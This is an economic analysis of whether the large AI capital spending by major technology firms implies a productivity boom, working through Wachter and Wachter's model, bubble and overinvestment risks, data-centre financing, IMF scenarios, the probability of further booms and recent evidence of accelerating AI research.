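Prices of AI equipment may be rising faster than prices in general. Carollo, Crane and other Federal Reserve economists found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that memory chips and other inputs for data centres had become more expensive. In October the research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 capex growth at nine large cloud companies from 50 to 60 percent, mainly because of higher server prices, component shortages and suppliers' demands for payment in advance (金融界, *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元*, 2026).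 If equipment cost 20 percent more in 2026 and 2027 than in earlier years, the June figures would imply a boom of 2.4. Better chips are a reason to adjust the other way, since a dollar of new equipment can do more computing than a dollar of old equipment.

The companies report their worldwide capex, while US GDP covers only production in the United States. The June paper puts AI capex at 2.4 percent of US GDP in 2026, well above the peak of about 1.5 percent that telecommunications investment reached in the late 1990s. The 2.4 percent figure overstates AI spending in the United States because it includes spending abroad. Including that spending affects the boom size, B, less. If a fifth of the spending had always gone abroad, leaving it out would reduce both the $2,452 billion and the $620 billion by a fifth, and B would still be 2.69. But the AI sector would start as a smaller share of the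 US economy, so the same boom would add less to GDP.

Each company may be counting on customers that the others also expect to win. Wachter and Wachter therefore repeat the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The lowest boom size is Amazon's, at 2.0, which means that productivity doubles. The others are 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle.

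Much of the variation comes from differences in how much the firms spent in 2022. Oracle spent only $5 billion, so its later spending is very large by comparison. Amazon spent $64 billion, 41 percent of the five firms' total, but that included warehouses and delivery operations. The other four firms together have a boom size of 3.2. The AI sector's starting share of GDP also depends on how much of the 2022 spending went to AI.

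Calculating the boom separately for each company does not fully remove the effect of competition. A company that expects to take customers from its rivals has a reason to expand even if AI has not become more productive, so its own figure can overstate the boom, just as the total can.

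## Could the spending be a mistake, and what do the data show so far?

To expect to break even on their spending, the five technology firms would have to believe in a boom size of 2.69. That belief could be wrong, or the firms could be spending for reasons that have little to do with productivity.

### How firms could come to overspend

Wachter and Wachter accept that managers may share an exaggerated view of what AI can do. In that case, customers refuse to pay for more AI, the investments lose money, share prices fall, and some firms miss interest payments or go bankrupt. Firms then let their equipment run down, and GDP ends up lower than the model predicts.

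The same model gives an idea of how wrong managers would have to be. Suppose they think that each dollar of AI equipment earns x a year more than it really does. They then keep buying until its true marginal product has fallen to r + δ − x, and they want more capital than they should by a factor of

((r + δ) / (r + δ − x))^(1/(1−α))

If capital costs 40 cents on the dollar each year and the capital share is one third, managers who imagine an extra 5 cents of yearly return on each dollar will want 1.22 times as much capital. The true boom would then be 2.2 instead of 2.69. To explain the whole expansion without any boom, managers would have to imagine 19 cents, which is more than the 15 percent return that investors require. Five firms would all have to make that error at once, so overoptimism could more easily exaggerate a boom than account for all of it.

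Firms can also overspend without misjudging the technology. As Wachter and Wachter note, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1980 that firms in a winner-take-all research race invest more in total than they would if they cooperated. Suppose five firms compete for a market worth $1,000 billion, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each firm will spend $160 billion, because at that point another $1 billion raises its chance of winning by about 0.1 percentage points, which is worth about $1 billion. The four losing firms will have spent a combined $640 billion and gained nothing, even though all five judged their chances correctly.

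Competition can hurt investors even if no firm wins outright. In April the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) warned that investment and financial markets could fall if companies came to expect thinner profit margins, "even if productivity gains are realized". Customers would then benefit from AI through lower prices, while the firms that built the data centres lost money.

Cheap finance is another possible cause. If shareholders overpay for AI companies, or lenders charge them too little, the companies go ahead with projects that could not earn back their true cost. A listener on Jessica Wachter's June call with The Capitol Forum asked whether firms might also be counting on a government bailout. Wachter replied that this isn't in the model and that a bailout would be "ridiculous". But a firm that expects one has less reason to worry about whether its investments will be profitable.

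### How an overvaluation can leave something behind

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), Ricardo Caballero, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a case in which AI share prices partly reflect real prospects and are partly a bubble. He supposes that investors overvalue AI capital for a while and that their optimism funds real equipment. If firms install enough of it before prices fall, the economy keeps a larger capital stock permanently.

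In this model AI capital does work that people used to do. Output is

Y = A × Kc^α × N^(1−α), with N = 1 + γ × Ka

where Kc is ordinary capital, Ka is AI capital and A is a constant. N is effective labour, meaning the human workforce, set at 1, plus the labour that AI supplies. Because firms can add AI labour in step with their machines, the marginal product of capital stops falling, and another unit earns as much as the last. Returns start to fall again only when shortages of data or power, or firms' own slowness to reorganise, prevent them from using more AI.

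Saving matters too. As AI spreads, income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, who save more as they get richer and settle for a lower return. In the long run they require ρ / (1 + θW), where W is their wealth, ρ (rho) is the return they would want if they had almost none, and θ (theta) is the strength of their wish to accumulate. The capital stock can hold steady only if its yearly payout covers depreciation and this return:

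payout per dollar of capital = δ + ρ / (1 + θW)

In an invented example, depreciation and ρ are both 10 percent, and capital pays out 16 percent while AI is spreading. The equation then holds only at the one level of wealth where owners accept 6 percent. Above that level, capital pays more than owners require, so they keep investing until the limits on AI use lower the payout. Below it, capital pays too little, and the economy returns to having hardly any AI.

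An economy that starts with little AI therefore stays there as long as investors value capital correctly. It can escape if they believe for a time in an extra return that does not exist. With these figures, an economy that has half the threshold amount of capital needs a belief in 2 extra percentage points a year, since (10 − 2) / (1 + 1/3) = 6. At three quarters of the threshold it needs only 1 point. But investors also become less optimistic as the results disappoint them. Caballero lets the imagined return x decline with time t according to

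x(t) = x(0) / (1 + h × t)

where h measures how quickly investors learn. If they start by imagining 3 points and h is 0.25, they still imagine 1 point after eight years, by which time the economy must have at least three quarters of the threshold capital. If they learn twice as fast, it has four years.

When the economy crosses the threshold in time, valuations still fall, but firms keep the equipment and interest rates settle lower than before. When it does not, valuations collapse and the extra capital gradually wears out. In either case, wages never fall below their starting level, although workers' share of income shrinks if AI spreads. The burden falls on the owners of capital, who hold assets whose price will fall and consume less while they finance the equipment.

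Caballero shows that this is possible but doesn't show that it is likely. The numbers behind the paper's figures are illustrative, and the threshold disappears if θ is zero, because owners then require the same return however rich they are. In the model, all investors hold the same belief and nobody defaults on a loan, so a failed transition cannot cause unemployment. Still, the model shows a weakness in inferring productivity from spending, because a return that investors only imagine raises capex just as a real boom would.

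### Do the defences of the estimate hold?

Wachter and Wachter reply to the race argument with their firm-by-firm estimates, but a firm's estimate can still be inflated by the customers it expects to take from rivals. If the firm also takes over the work those rivals' staff did, its own z rises even though nobody has become more productive. The boom size inferred for a single firm is then its expected productivity gain multiplied by the expected growth in its market share. If all five firms expected to double their share, which they could not all do at once, the combined boom would shrink from 2.69 to about 1.35, and Amazon's spending would imply no productivity gain. Wachter and Wachter concede that if some of the firms fail, less capital will survive and GDP will grow less.

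They also argue that their figure could be too low, because firms with monopoly power would invest less after a given boom. That is true of a company that already has a monopoly, but one trying to gain a monopoly may overbuild to drive out competitors. On the June call, Teddy Downey suggested that firms were "spending now, but to monopolize later", and Wachter agreed that each might be assuming it would win. Monopoly could therefore bias the estimate in either direction.

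Managers who dislike risk, or who prefer a quiet life, would also invest too little. This describes many companies, but it doesn't seem to fit firms that now invest more cash than their businesses generate.

Wachter's more general defence is that America's largest companies have allocated their capital well over the past 20 years or so. Downey disagreed, arguing that they had grown by buying competitors and that Meta had failed at almost everything it built itself, including its virtual world, the metaverse. The record is also weaker evidence than it looks, since these companies are large partly because their earlier investments succeeded, and a list of them leaves out firms whose investments failed. Those earlier investments were also much smaller. The five firms spent about $97 billion in 2020, roughly an eighth of what they are spending in 2026.

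The replies make it hard to dismiss the whole expansion as a mistake. They leave plenty of room for a boom well below 2.69.

### Railways, fibre and chips

Investors can lose money on a technology that works. The panic of 1893 pushed many American railway companies into receivership, but trains kept running on their tracks. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed, and several went bankrupt soon afterwards. Wachter told The Capitol Forum that capital had probably gone to the wrong places then, at least with hindsight, but that "all of those fiber optic cables are humming right now". In both cases the technology raised productivity, but companies built too much or too early. AI spending would be a worse mistake if AI turned out not to raise productivity.

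In the worked example from the single-boom model, firms have expanded their capital from $620 billion to $1,669 billion because they believe in a boom that raises productivity by a factor of 2.69. The table shows what happens if productivity has actually risen by that factor, by a factor of 1.5, or not at all. All the figures are new calculations with the published model.

| True boom size | Output ($bn a year) | Extra output from the last dollar of capital | Return after depreciation | Years until firms need to buy equipment again |
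|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.69 | 2,002 | 40 cents | 15 percent | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1,356 | 27 cents | 2 percent | 2.0 |
| 1 (no boom) | 1,035 | 21 cents | −4 percent | 3.4 |

With a boom of 1.5, investors do badly, but output is still far above the $744 billion the sector produced before. Even with no boom, output is $291 billion higher because firms have more equipment. GDP includes this gain in full, since it does not deduct depreciation, but replacing the additional equipment as it wears out costs $262 billion a year, almost as much as the gain. A rise in the AI sector's output therefore does not by itself show that the investment was worthwhile.

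The last column shows an important difference between AI and railways or fibre. Buyers of a bankrupt railway or cable network got something that would last for decades, so demand had time to catch up. AI chips lose their value within a few years. If the firms in the example stopped buying equipment, ordinary depreciation would return their capital to its old level in three and a half years. Only the buildings and power connections would last long enough for demand to catch up, as the cables did.

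### Ten trillion dollars of data centres

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, gives the most detailed estimate of upcoming US data-centre construction in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). He starts with the cost of a 200-megawatt data-centre campus. The computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, the building $2.2 billion and the additional power supply $0.4 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. In the central scenario, 183 gigawatts of new capacity start up by 2032 and another 117 later. Together they require $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP a year. The scenario assumes that a further 227 gigawatts of announced projects are never completed.

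The total is uncertain. A later version of the paper puts it at nearly $9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026). Either figure is very large by historical standards. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that investment in railways was 2.24 percent of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890, and that investment in telecommunications and fibre was 1.10 percent between 1996 and 2003. He has cautioned that the historical estimates use different methods and that the railway estimate may be too low because it excludes locomotives and rolling stock, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

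Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast of $10.3 trillion over eight years averages almost $1.3 trillion a year, which does not fit a single boom. In the one-boom example, investment falls to $417 billion a year once firms have caught up. If the forecast is right, either there will be further booms or firms will keep building more than the first one justifies.

In the third quarter of 2025, the largest technology firms spent more on investment than they earned from operations for the first time, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's blog, Liberty Street Economics. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the five firms' capex to exceed their operating cash flow for 2026 as a whole. The firms have therefore turned to the bond market. Large cloud companies' share of investment-grade borrowing has risen from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years,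 according to *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* by Georgieva (2026), the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

Much of the remaining money comes through separate companies set up to own a data centre. Outside investors and lenders fund the data centre, and a technology firm signs a long lease and pays rent that covers the interest. Van Nieuwerburgh's main example is Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Lenders like these deals because the tenant has excellent credit, and the tenant likes them because they keep its reported debt low.

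The risk remains, though, and it can be hard to see. If lenders provide $8 billion for a data centre that costs $10 billion, a 25 percent fall in its value wipes out the owners' $2 billion and leaves the lenders $0.5 billion short. AI equipment can lose that much value in a year of normal use, so the loan is safe only if the tenant keeps paying. Many such loans depend on the same few tenants. The Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) nevertheless described the risks to financial stability in January as moderate, provided that AI firms met high expectations for their earnings.

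### What a loss of confidence would cost

The IMF's October *World Economic Outlook* (2026) simulates three paths for AI. Deniz Igan, who heads the world economy division in the IMF's research department, discussed them with the Chinese outlet Yicai. *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管* (葛, 2026) gives the figures, all as differences from the IMF's main forecast.

| | World GDP | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong returns | 0.6 percent higher by 2029, nearly 1 percent in the long run | Total factor productivity rises by 0.8 percent over ten years, two thirds of it in the first five |
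| Supply bottlenecks | 0.2 percent higher by 2029 | US inflation is 0.4 points higher by 2028 and the Federal Reserve raises its rate by about 0.7 points |
| Market correction | 1.1 percent lower by 2028 | US share prices fall by 20 percent; GDP falls by 1.8 percent in the US and 1.7 percent in Asian economies that supply AI hardware |

In the correction, productivity gains fail to arrive on time, investors reassess technology companies' profits, and borrowing becomes harder for everyone. Asian exporters lose orders for hardware. A milder scenario from October 2025 took 0.4 percent off world growth, according to the IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech Driven Boom* (2026). The IMF does not regard the correction as a forecast and has not said which path is most likely, as 凤凰网's *全球豪赌AI，国际货币基金组织推演三种结局* (2026) notes. Even in the IMF's main forecast, the surge in AI demand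 slows, according to Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

The IMF's good scenario is much more modest than any in Wachter and Wachter, whose most cautious case raises US GDP by more than 5 percent by 2030. This is partly because the IMF covers the whole world and compares the scenario with a forecast that already includes heavy AI investment. Georgieva is more hopeful and thinks AI could add about half a percentage point to world growth every year for a decade, or roughly 5 percent in total.

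Georgieva fears that people expect too much too soon. 凤凰网 quotes her as saying that they may be disappointed and withdraw if productivity does not improve immediately. This is close to Caballero's failed transition, in which investors lose faith before firms have installed enough capital. Another danger is that AI companies depend on one another. Cloud companies invest in AI developers, which spend the money on computing power from those same cloud companies. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the cloud company's computing power, the cloud company records $10 billion of revenue although no outside customer has paid for anything, and that revenue stops when the investment does.

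### What the economy has gained so far

On its own, the demand for construction and equipment adds little to GDP. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates this gain with FRB/US, a 284-equation model that Federal Reserve staff have used since 1996. He starts with spending on computers, communications equipment and data-centre construction, which by the third quarter of 2026 exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. He assumes that three quarters of this extra spending goes to imports, including about 90 percent of the spending on computers but only a tenth of the spending on construction. That leaves around 0.3 percent of GDP for American producers, and GDP in the simulation rises by about the same amount. Higher interest rates limit any further effect by holding back housing and similar investment.

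Rising share prices have contributed a similar amount, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Together the two effects have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and reduced unemployment by 0.3 percentage points.

Van Nieuwerburgh, by contrast, says in Columbia Business School's *Financial Risk Hiding Inside AI Boom* that the United States would "basically be in a recession right now without data centers". Furman's method is better suited to that question because it subtracts imports and allows for what the Federal Reserve would have done if firms had spent less. But his result depends on one model and a rough import share of 75 percent. If the share were only 50 percent, American producers would receive about twice as much of the spending, although Furman thinks it could be higher than 75 percent.

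A reversal in the simulation lowers growth by half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which is far from a recession. In the IMF's correction scenario, the United States loses about three times the 0.6 percent that Furman thinks it has gained. In FRB/US, a fall has roughly the opposite effect of a rise, whereas the IMF's scenario also includes tighter credit for other borrowers. A wave of defaults among indebted data-centre owners could tighten credit too.

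Furman's simulation leaves productivity out, so it is not evidence for or against a boom. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists reach a similar conclusion. Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on national productivity up to mid-2026, and they think the recent improvement in US productivity growth mostly began before generative AI. They still expect large, lasting gains eventually. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all so far.

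A sudden boom before 2024 should have nearly doubled the AI sector's output at once, adding about $695 billion a year, or 2.7 percent of 2022 GDP. A gain of that size should be visible by now, so its absence counts against the idea. The gain could be missing because the boom came in smaller steps, or because AI developers use much of their computing power to train models and run experiments, which may produce saleable services only later. The firms could also have overestimated the boom.

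Revenue data are more encouraging. According to Carollo and colleagues, AI developers' sales have grown extremely fast and now make up a noticeable part of the software industry's output. The single-boom model gives a target for judging these sales. Each dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year after running costs, so $1,669 billion of capital has to earn $668 billion a year, compared with $248 billion for the capital the firms had before. Tracking their purchases year by year to the end of 2027 gives a larger stock, which has to earn $865 billion a year. The new equipment must therefore bring in an extra $420 billion to $617 billion a year. Money that cloud companies have given to AI developers should not count towards this, since it shows only that investors are still willing to pay.

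Investors already have doubts about the spending. 凤凰网 reports that in the week of the IMF's October meeting, worries about borrowing costs and AI developers' profits pushed down the prices of chipmakers' shares and of bonds issued by the cloud company CoreWeave, and two Australian data-centre firms postponed their stock-market listings.

### Telling a late gain from a missing one

For several years, a technology that takes time to pay off and one that never will can look the same in national productivity figures. Suppose AI makes the firms that use it intensively 5 percent more productive, and those firms produce a tenth of US output. National productivity rises by only 0.5 percent, which is too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations if it is spread over a few years. Comparing those firms with similar ones that use little AI would show the full 5 percent gain. If heavy users still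 have no lead after several years, it becomes hard to argue that AI just needs more time.

The market for computing power could give an earlier answer, as long as prices and use are read together. A successful expansion of supply lowers rents for computing power, so falling rents alone are not bad news. If rents fall while customers outside the industry buy much more computing, AI is probably useful but perhaps unprofitable. If data centres stand idle as rents fall, firms have built too much. In *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (2026), Morgan Bazilian, who directs the Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines, lists signals that could justify the spending, including how fully data centres are used, the cash they generate, lenders' willingness to take on more debt and whether new sites actually get power. A finished data centre waiting for a grid connection is a clear case of delay,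 since firms have paid for equipment that cannot yet produce anything.

Company profits will take longer. On the call with The Capitol Forum, Wachter's test was that the firms' earnings must rise by a factor of roughly 2.7 by 2030, in line with their productivity. She also said the gains might come in 2028 or not until 2034, so disappointing profits in 2030 would be evidence against the estimate but would not disprove it.

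The level at which investment settles after the surge is more informative about whether the spending was a mistake than a fall in share prices or investment. Neither fall can decide the question, because valuations drop in both of Caballero's outcomes and investment drops after any successful surge. But firms replace worn-out equipment only if it has been profitable. In the single-boom example, they keep spending $417 billion a year if the boom size was 2.69, about $230 billion if it was 1.5, and $155 billion if there was no boom. AI equipment wears out so quickly that firms would have to decide whether to replace it within about four years of the last big purchases.

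## How does the chance of further booms change the path to 2030?

In the single-boom model, firms stop expanding once they have caught up, because they expect no further boom. Wachter and Wachter drop that assumption from 2028 onward. Firms that think another boom may come next year start building for it now. If it does not come, they have more equipment than they can use profitably.

### Building for a boom that has not happened

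Equipment ordered this year starts producing next year, so a firm has to choose its capital before it knows next year's productivity. Write p for the boom probability, the chance of a boom in the following year. If the boom comes, the marginal product of a given capital stock rises by a factor of e^((1−α)ξ), which is 1.93 for a boom size of 2.69. If it does not, the marginal product stays where it is. The average of the two outcomes is

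Ω(p) = (1 − p) + p × e^((1−α)ξ)

Wachter and Wachter call Ω (omega) the boom option value. It equals 1 when firms expect no boom and 1.47 when they see a 50 percent chance. Firms now invest until the marginal product they expect on average, not the one they have today, has fallen to 40 cents on the dollar. Desired capital becomes

K* = z × (α × Ω(p) / (r + δ))^(1/(1−α))

With a capital share of one third, the outer exponent is 1.5. Raising p from zero to 50 percent therefore multiplies desired capital by 1.47^1.5, or 1.78. The AI sector's desired capital rises from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion, although its productivity has not changed.

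Firms break even on this extra equipment only on average. If there is no boom, the last dollar of the $2,966 billion installed produces 27 cents a year, a return of 2 percent after depreciation. If there is a boom, it produces 53 cents, a return of 28 percent. The average of the two returns is 15 percent, which is what investors require.

Uncertainty itself slightly discourages investment in this model, despite the name "option value". A 50 percent chance of a boom that multiplies productivity by 2.69 raises expected productivity by 85 percent and leads firms to want 78 percent more capital. If they knew for certain that productivity would rise by 85 percent, they would want 85 percent more capital.

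### What firms buy on each branch

In the model, a boom can happen in 2029, in 2030, in both years or in neither. The table shows what firms would invest if they could adjust their capital within a year. The 2030 investment figures were calculated for this report with the published formulas, and the rest come from the paper. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Boom in 2029 | Boom in 2030 | Scenario | Investment 2028 | Investment 2029 | Investment 2030 | Capital wanted afterwards |
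|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Moderate | 1,715 | 741 | −461 | 1,763 |
| No | Yes | Transformative | 1,715 | 741 | 2,520 | 4,745 |
| Yes | No | Transformative | 1,715 | 5,758 | −1,242 | 4,745 |
| Yes | Yes | Singularity | 1,715 | 5,758 | 6,783 | 12,769 |

Investment in 2028 is the same on every branch because nobody yet knows what will happen in 2029. Firms replace the capital that wears out and add the $1,297 billion of capital that the chance of a boom has made worthwhile.

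If 2029 brings no boom, firms spend $741 billion to maintain the extra equipment because there is another 50 percent chance of a boom in 2030. If 2029 does bring a boom, they want 2.69 times the capital they have just built.

In 2030 the boom probability drops to about 4 percent a year, its long-run level, so firms have much less reason to hold spare capacity. On the branch with no further boom, they own $2,966 billion of equipment and want $1,763 billion. A year's depreciation removes $741 billion, so they would have to sell another $461 billion to reach that level. Sales between AI companies don't reduce the sector's total, so the buyers would have to come from outside it. Without such buyers, firms would buy no new equipment for almost two years while the excess wore out.

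The excess is even larger, more than $3.2 trillion, if a boom comes in 2029 and none follows in 2030. Firms then stop buying equipment, even though productivity has risen more than sevenfold since 2022, because they had also built for a boom in 2030.

Wachter and Wachter regard negative investment as an artefact of assuming that firms adjust instantly. In a slower scenario, firms start with $1,669 billion of capital and close a third of the gap each year from 2028. If no further boom comes, they invest about $850 billion in 2028, $814 billion in 2029 and $389 billion in 2030. Their capital peaks at $2,389 billion, so the excess is about half as large as with instant adjustment. Shortages of chips and power therefore offer some protection against overbuilding, because slower building gives firms time to learn more before they commit all the money.

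### Why two coin flips?

In the model, the boom probability is close to zero before 2028, 50 percent in each of 2028 and 2029, and about 4 percent after that. Each year's probability is for a boom in the following year, so the possible booms fall in 2029 and 2030. Wachter and Wachter treat the two draws as independent. The moderate scenario, with no further boom, and the singularity scenario, with two further booms, therefore each have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent. The transformative scenario has one further boom, which can come in either year, so its probability is 50 percent.

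By these numbers, at least one further boom is 75 percent likely. Windfall Trust still advises treating the transformative and singularity scenarios as tail cases and using the moderate one as the benchmark. That advice makes sense only for someone who thinks a 50 percent chance of a boom each year is much too high.

Jessica Wachter defended the 50 percent figure on the June call with The Capitol Forum by saying that "the best way to model nobody knows is a coin flip". Mathematically, the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, but this is not evidence about how often booms happen.

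The probabilities also depend on which question a person claims to know nothing about. Someone with no idea whether another boom will come by 2030 could put the chance at 50 percent, which works out at 29 percent a year. Someone with no idea how many booms will come could give each of the three scenarios a one-third chance. To make GDP in 2030 as uncertain as possible, the yearly probability should be about 65 percent, because a second further boom adds much more to GDP than the first.

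On the call, Teddy Downey asked why the chance should not be 30 percent. Wachter answered that in 2007, most forecasters had no scenario for the 2008 financial crisis, even at a low probability. This is a good reason to include a singularity scenario, but it does not justify giving it a probability of one in four.

The choice of boom probability has a large effect on the average outcome. The table below shows a new calculation that keeps the boom size at 2.69 and changes only the probability of a boom in the window.

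| Boom probability in each year of the window | No further boom | One | Two | Average cumulative growth from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 50 percent | 25 percent | 26 percent |
| 30 percent | 49 percent | 42 percent | 9 percent | 16 percent |
| 10 percent | 81 percent | 18 percent | 1 percent | 8 percent |

Wachter and Wachter cite some outside forecasts. In March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the median date for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) at about 2028, with a quarter of the probability falling after 2031. That implies a chance of about 21 percent a year between those dates. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, respondents gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047, which implies about 3 percent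 a year in between. The survey is old by the standards of AI, and outperforming humans at every task is a much higher bar than a boom in one sector. Still, both annual rates are far below 50 percent, and the forecasts are not about productivity.

The length of the window matters as much as the probability. Wachter and Wachter chose two years because many industry forecasts run to the early 2030s and become vague after that. They argue that the rough size of the results does not depend on the interval, which is true if the window moves but not if it gets longer. Adding a third year with a 50 percent chance of a boom would allow up to three further booms and raise average growth from 26 to 50 percent. Some industry forecasts would need that third boom. For example, Wachter and Wachter interpret Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" as 300 million additional workers who each produce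 $175,000 a year. That would multiply the AI sector's output after 2027 by about 22, the equivalent of three booms.

Every boom in the model is also the same size, though Wachter said on the call that the next one could be larger or smaller. The coin flip covers only whether a boom arrives, not how big it is, although Wachter said it in a sense covers both. If the second boom were half as large on a logarithmic scale, multiplying productivity by 1.64, growth in the transformative scenario would be 11 percent instead of 20.

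Treating the two years as independent is hard to reconcile with the paper's own reasoning. Wachter and Wachter argue that the first boom leads people to raise their estimate of how likely booms are. By the same logic, a boom in 2029 should raise the odds of one in 2030, and a year without one should lower them. If the second year has a 75 percent chance of repeating the first, the moderate and singularity scenarios each have a probability of 37.5 percent, and the probability of the middle scenario falls to 25 percent.

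### Why 50 percent cannot last

A firm is worth the sum of its future profits, each discounted at the required return. That sum is finite only if profits grow more slowly on average than the discount rate. In the model this means

p × (e^ξ − 1) < r

The left-hand side is expected productivity growth. At a probability of 50 percent it is 0.5 × 1.69, or 85 percent a year, compared with a required return of 15 percent. A dollar of profit this year becomes $1.85 next year on average, which is worth $1.60 today. The profit from the year after that is worth $2.58 today, and each later year's profit is worth more than the last, so the sum of these present values has no limit.

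With a boom size of 2.69 and a required return of 15 percent, the permanent probability has to stay below 8.9 percent. If investors required only 10 percent, the limit would be 5.9 percent.

The condition rules out a permanent 50 percent chance of a further boom unless booms are small, but it does not require the window to be two years. Values stay finite for any window that eventually ends, even one that lasts ten years. With a required return of 15 percent, a permanent 50 percent chance is possible if each boom raises productivity by less than 30 percent. Booms of that size would be closer to a steady stream of moderate advances, which may describe the investment data since 2024 better than one large jump.

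### Size or probability?

The chance of further booms also casts doubt on the estimate of the first one. Wachter and Wachter inferred a boom size of 2.69 by assuming that firms ignored the chance of another boom until 2028, which they call "admittedly unrealistic". If firms were already building for later booms, less of their spending reflects productivity gains they have already seen.

Spending reveals only how much capital firms want compared with before. If they expected no boom in 2022, that ratio is

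K*(after) / K*(before) = B × Ω(p)^(1/(1−α))

where B is the boom size. The capex figures put the left-hand side at 2.69, and many combinations of B and p give the same result. Wachter and Wachter set p to zero, which makes Ω equal to 1 and B equal to 2.69.

Now suppose that firms saw a 50 percent chance of another boom throughout 2024 to 2027. Raising both sides to the power of two thirds and writing x for B^(2/3) gives

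x × (0.5 + 0.5x) = 2.69^(2/3) = 1.93

This is the quadratic equation x² + x − 3.87 = 0. Its positive solution is x = 1.53, so B = 1.53^1.5 = 1.89.

The smaller boom size then also applies to every later boom. One boom of 1.89 multiplies the AI sector's output by 1.91, including a small allowance for the long-run boom probability. Since the sector starts at about 3.1 percent of GDP, GDP rises by 3.1 × 0.91, or 2.8 percent. The sector's output reaches 3.61 times its starting level after a second boom and 6.83 times after a third, which puts GDP 8 and 18 percent above its starting level. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, and only its first row comes from the paper.

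| Boom probability firms had in mind, 2024–2027 | Implied boom size | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.69 | 5 percent | 20 percent | 58 percent |
| 10 percent | 2.40 | 4 percent | 15 percent | 40 percent |
| 25 percent | 2.14 | 4 percent | 11 percent | 27 percent |
| 50 percent | 1.89 | 3 percent | 8 percent | 18 percent |

Wachter and Wachter say in the paper that anticipation would make the boom "somewhat" smaller, and in their slides they list it as a reason the estimate could be too high. The effect on the scenarios is much larger than "somewhat" implies. The singularity scenario loses more than two thirds of its growth because the smaller boom compounds three times.

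Some evidence suggests that firms were looking ahead. Alphabet has agreed to supply customers with several gigawatts of its own AI chips, with most of the revenue expected in 2027, and its leases on buildings not yet in use start as late as 2031. Meta attributed part of its higher 2026 budget to "future year capacity". But a company also has to order early to serve its existing customers, so these commitments do not show that it expects a boom. If firms allowed for a 50 percent chance of a further boom only in their 2027 spending, the implied boom size would be 2.08.

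The expectation of another boom could also explain why the five firms are on course to own $2,162 billion of AI capital by the end of 2027, more than a boom of 2.69 alone justifies. They would want exactly that much after a boom of 2.69 if they saw a 20 percent chance of another. But they would want the same amount if the first boom had been 2.22 and the chance of another were 50 percent, or if the first had been 3.49 and they expected no others, so we can't tell from the total which case is right.

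Current earnings can help show whether firms expect another boom. If the first boom was 1.89 and firms have built for a 50 percent chance of another, their last dollar of equipment earns only 32 cents a year until that boom arrives. If the first boom was 2.69 and they expect no other, it earns 40 cents. The rents in Carpinelli and colleagues' data are still far above both figures, but once the shortage of computing power ends, low rents combined with continued heavy building would suggest that firms expect another boom.

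### What the pace of AI progress says about the odds

The most detailed recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR thinks AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

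Outsiders cannot fully check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise an unchanged pace. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that much faster progress could follow. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' effective work must rise four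 to nine times, the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra estimates about ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first, and Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If better models keep making researchers faster, progress compounds, and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The steps rest on a very simple model of research and on employees' impressions of their own speed. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Another large advance in model capabilities before 2030 therefore looks likely.

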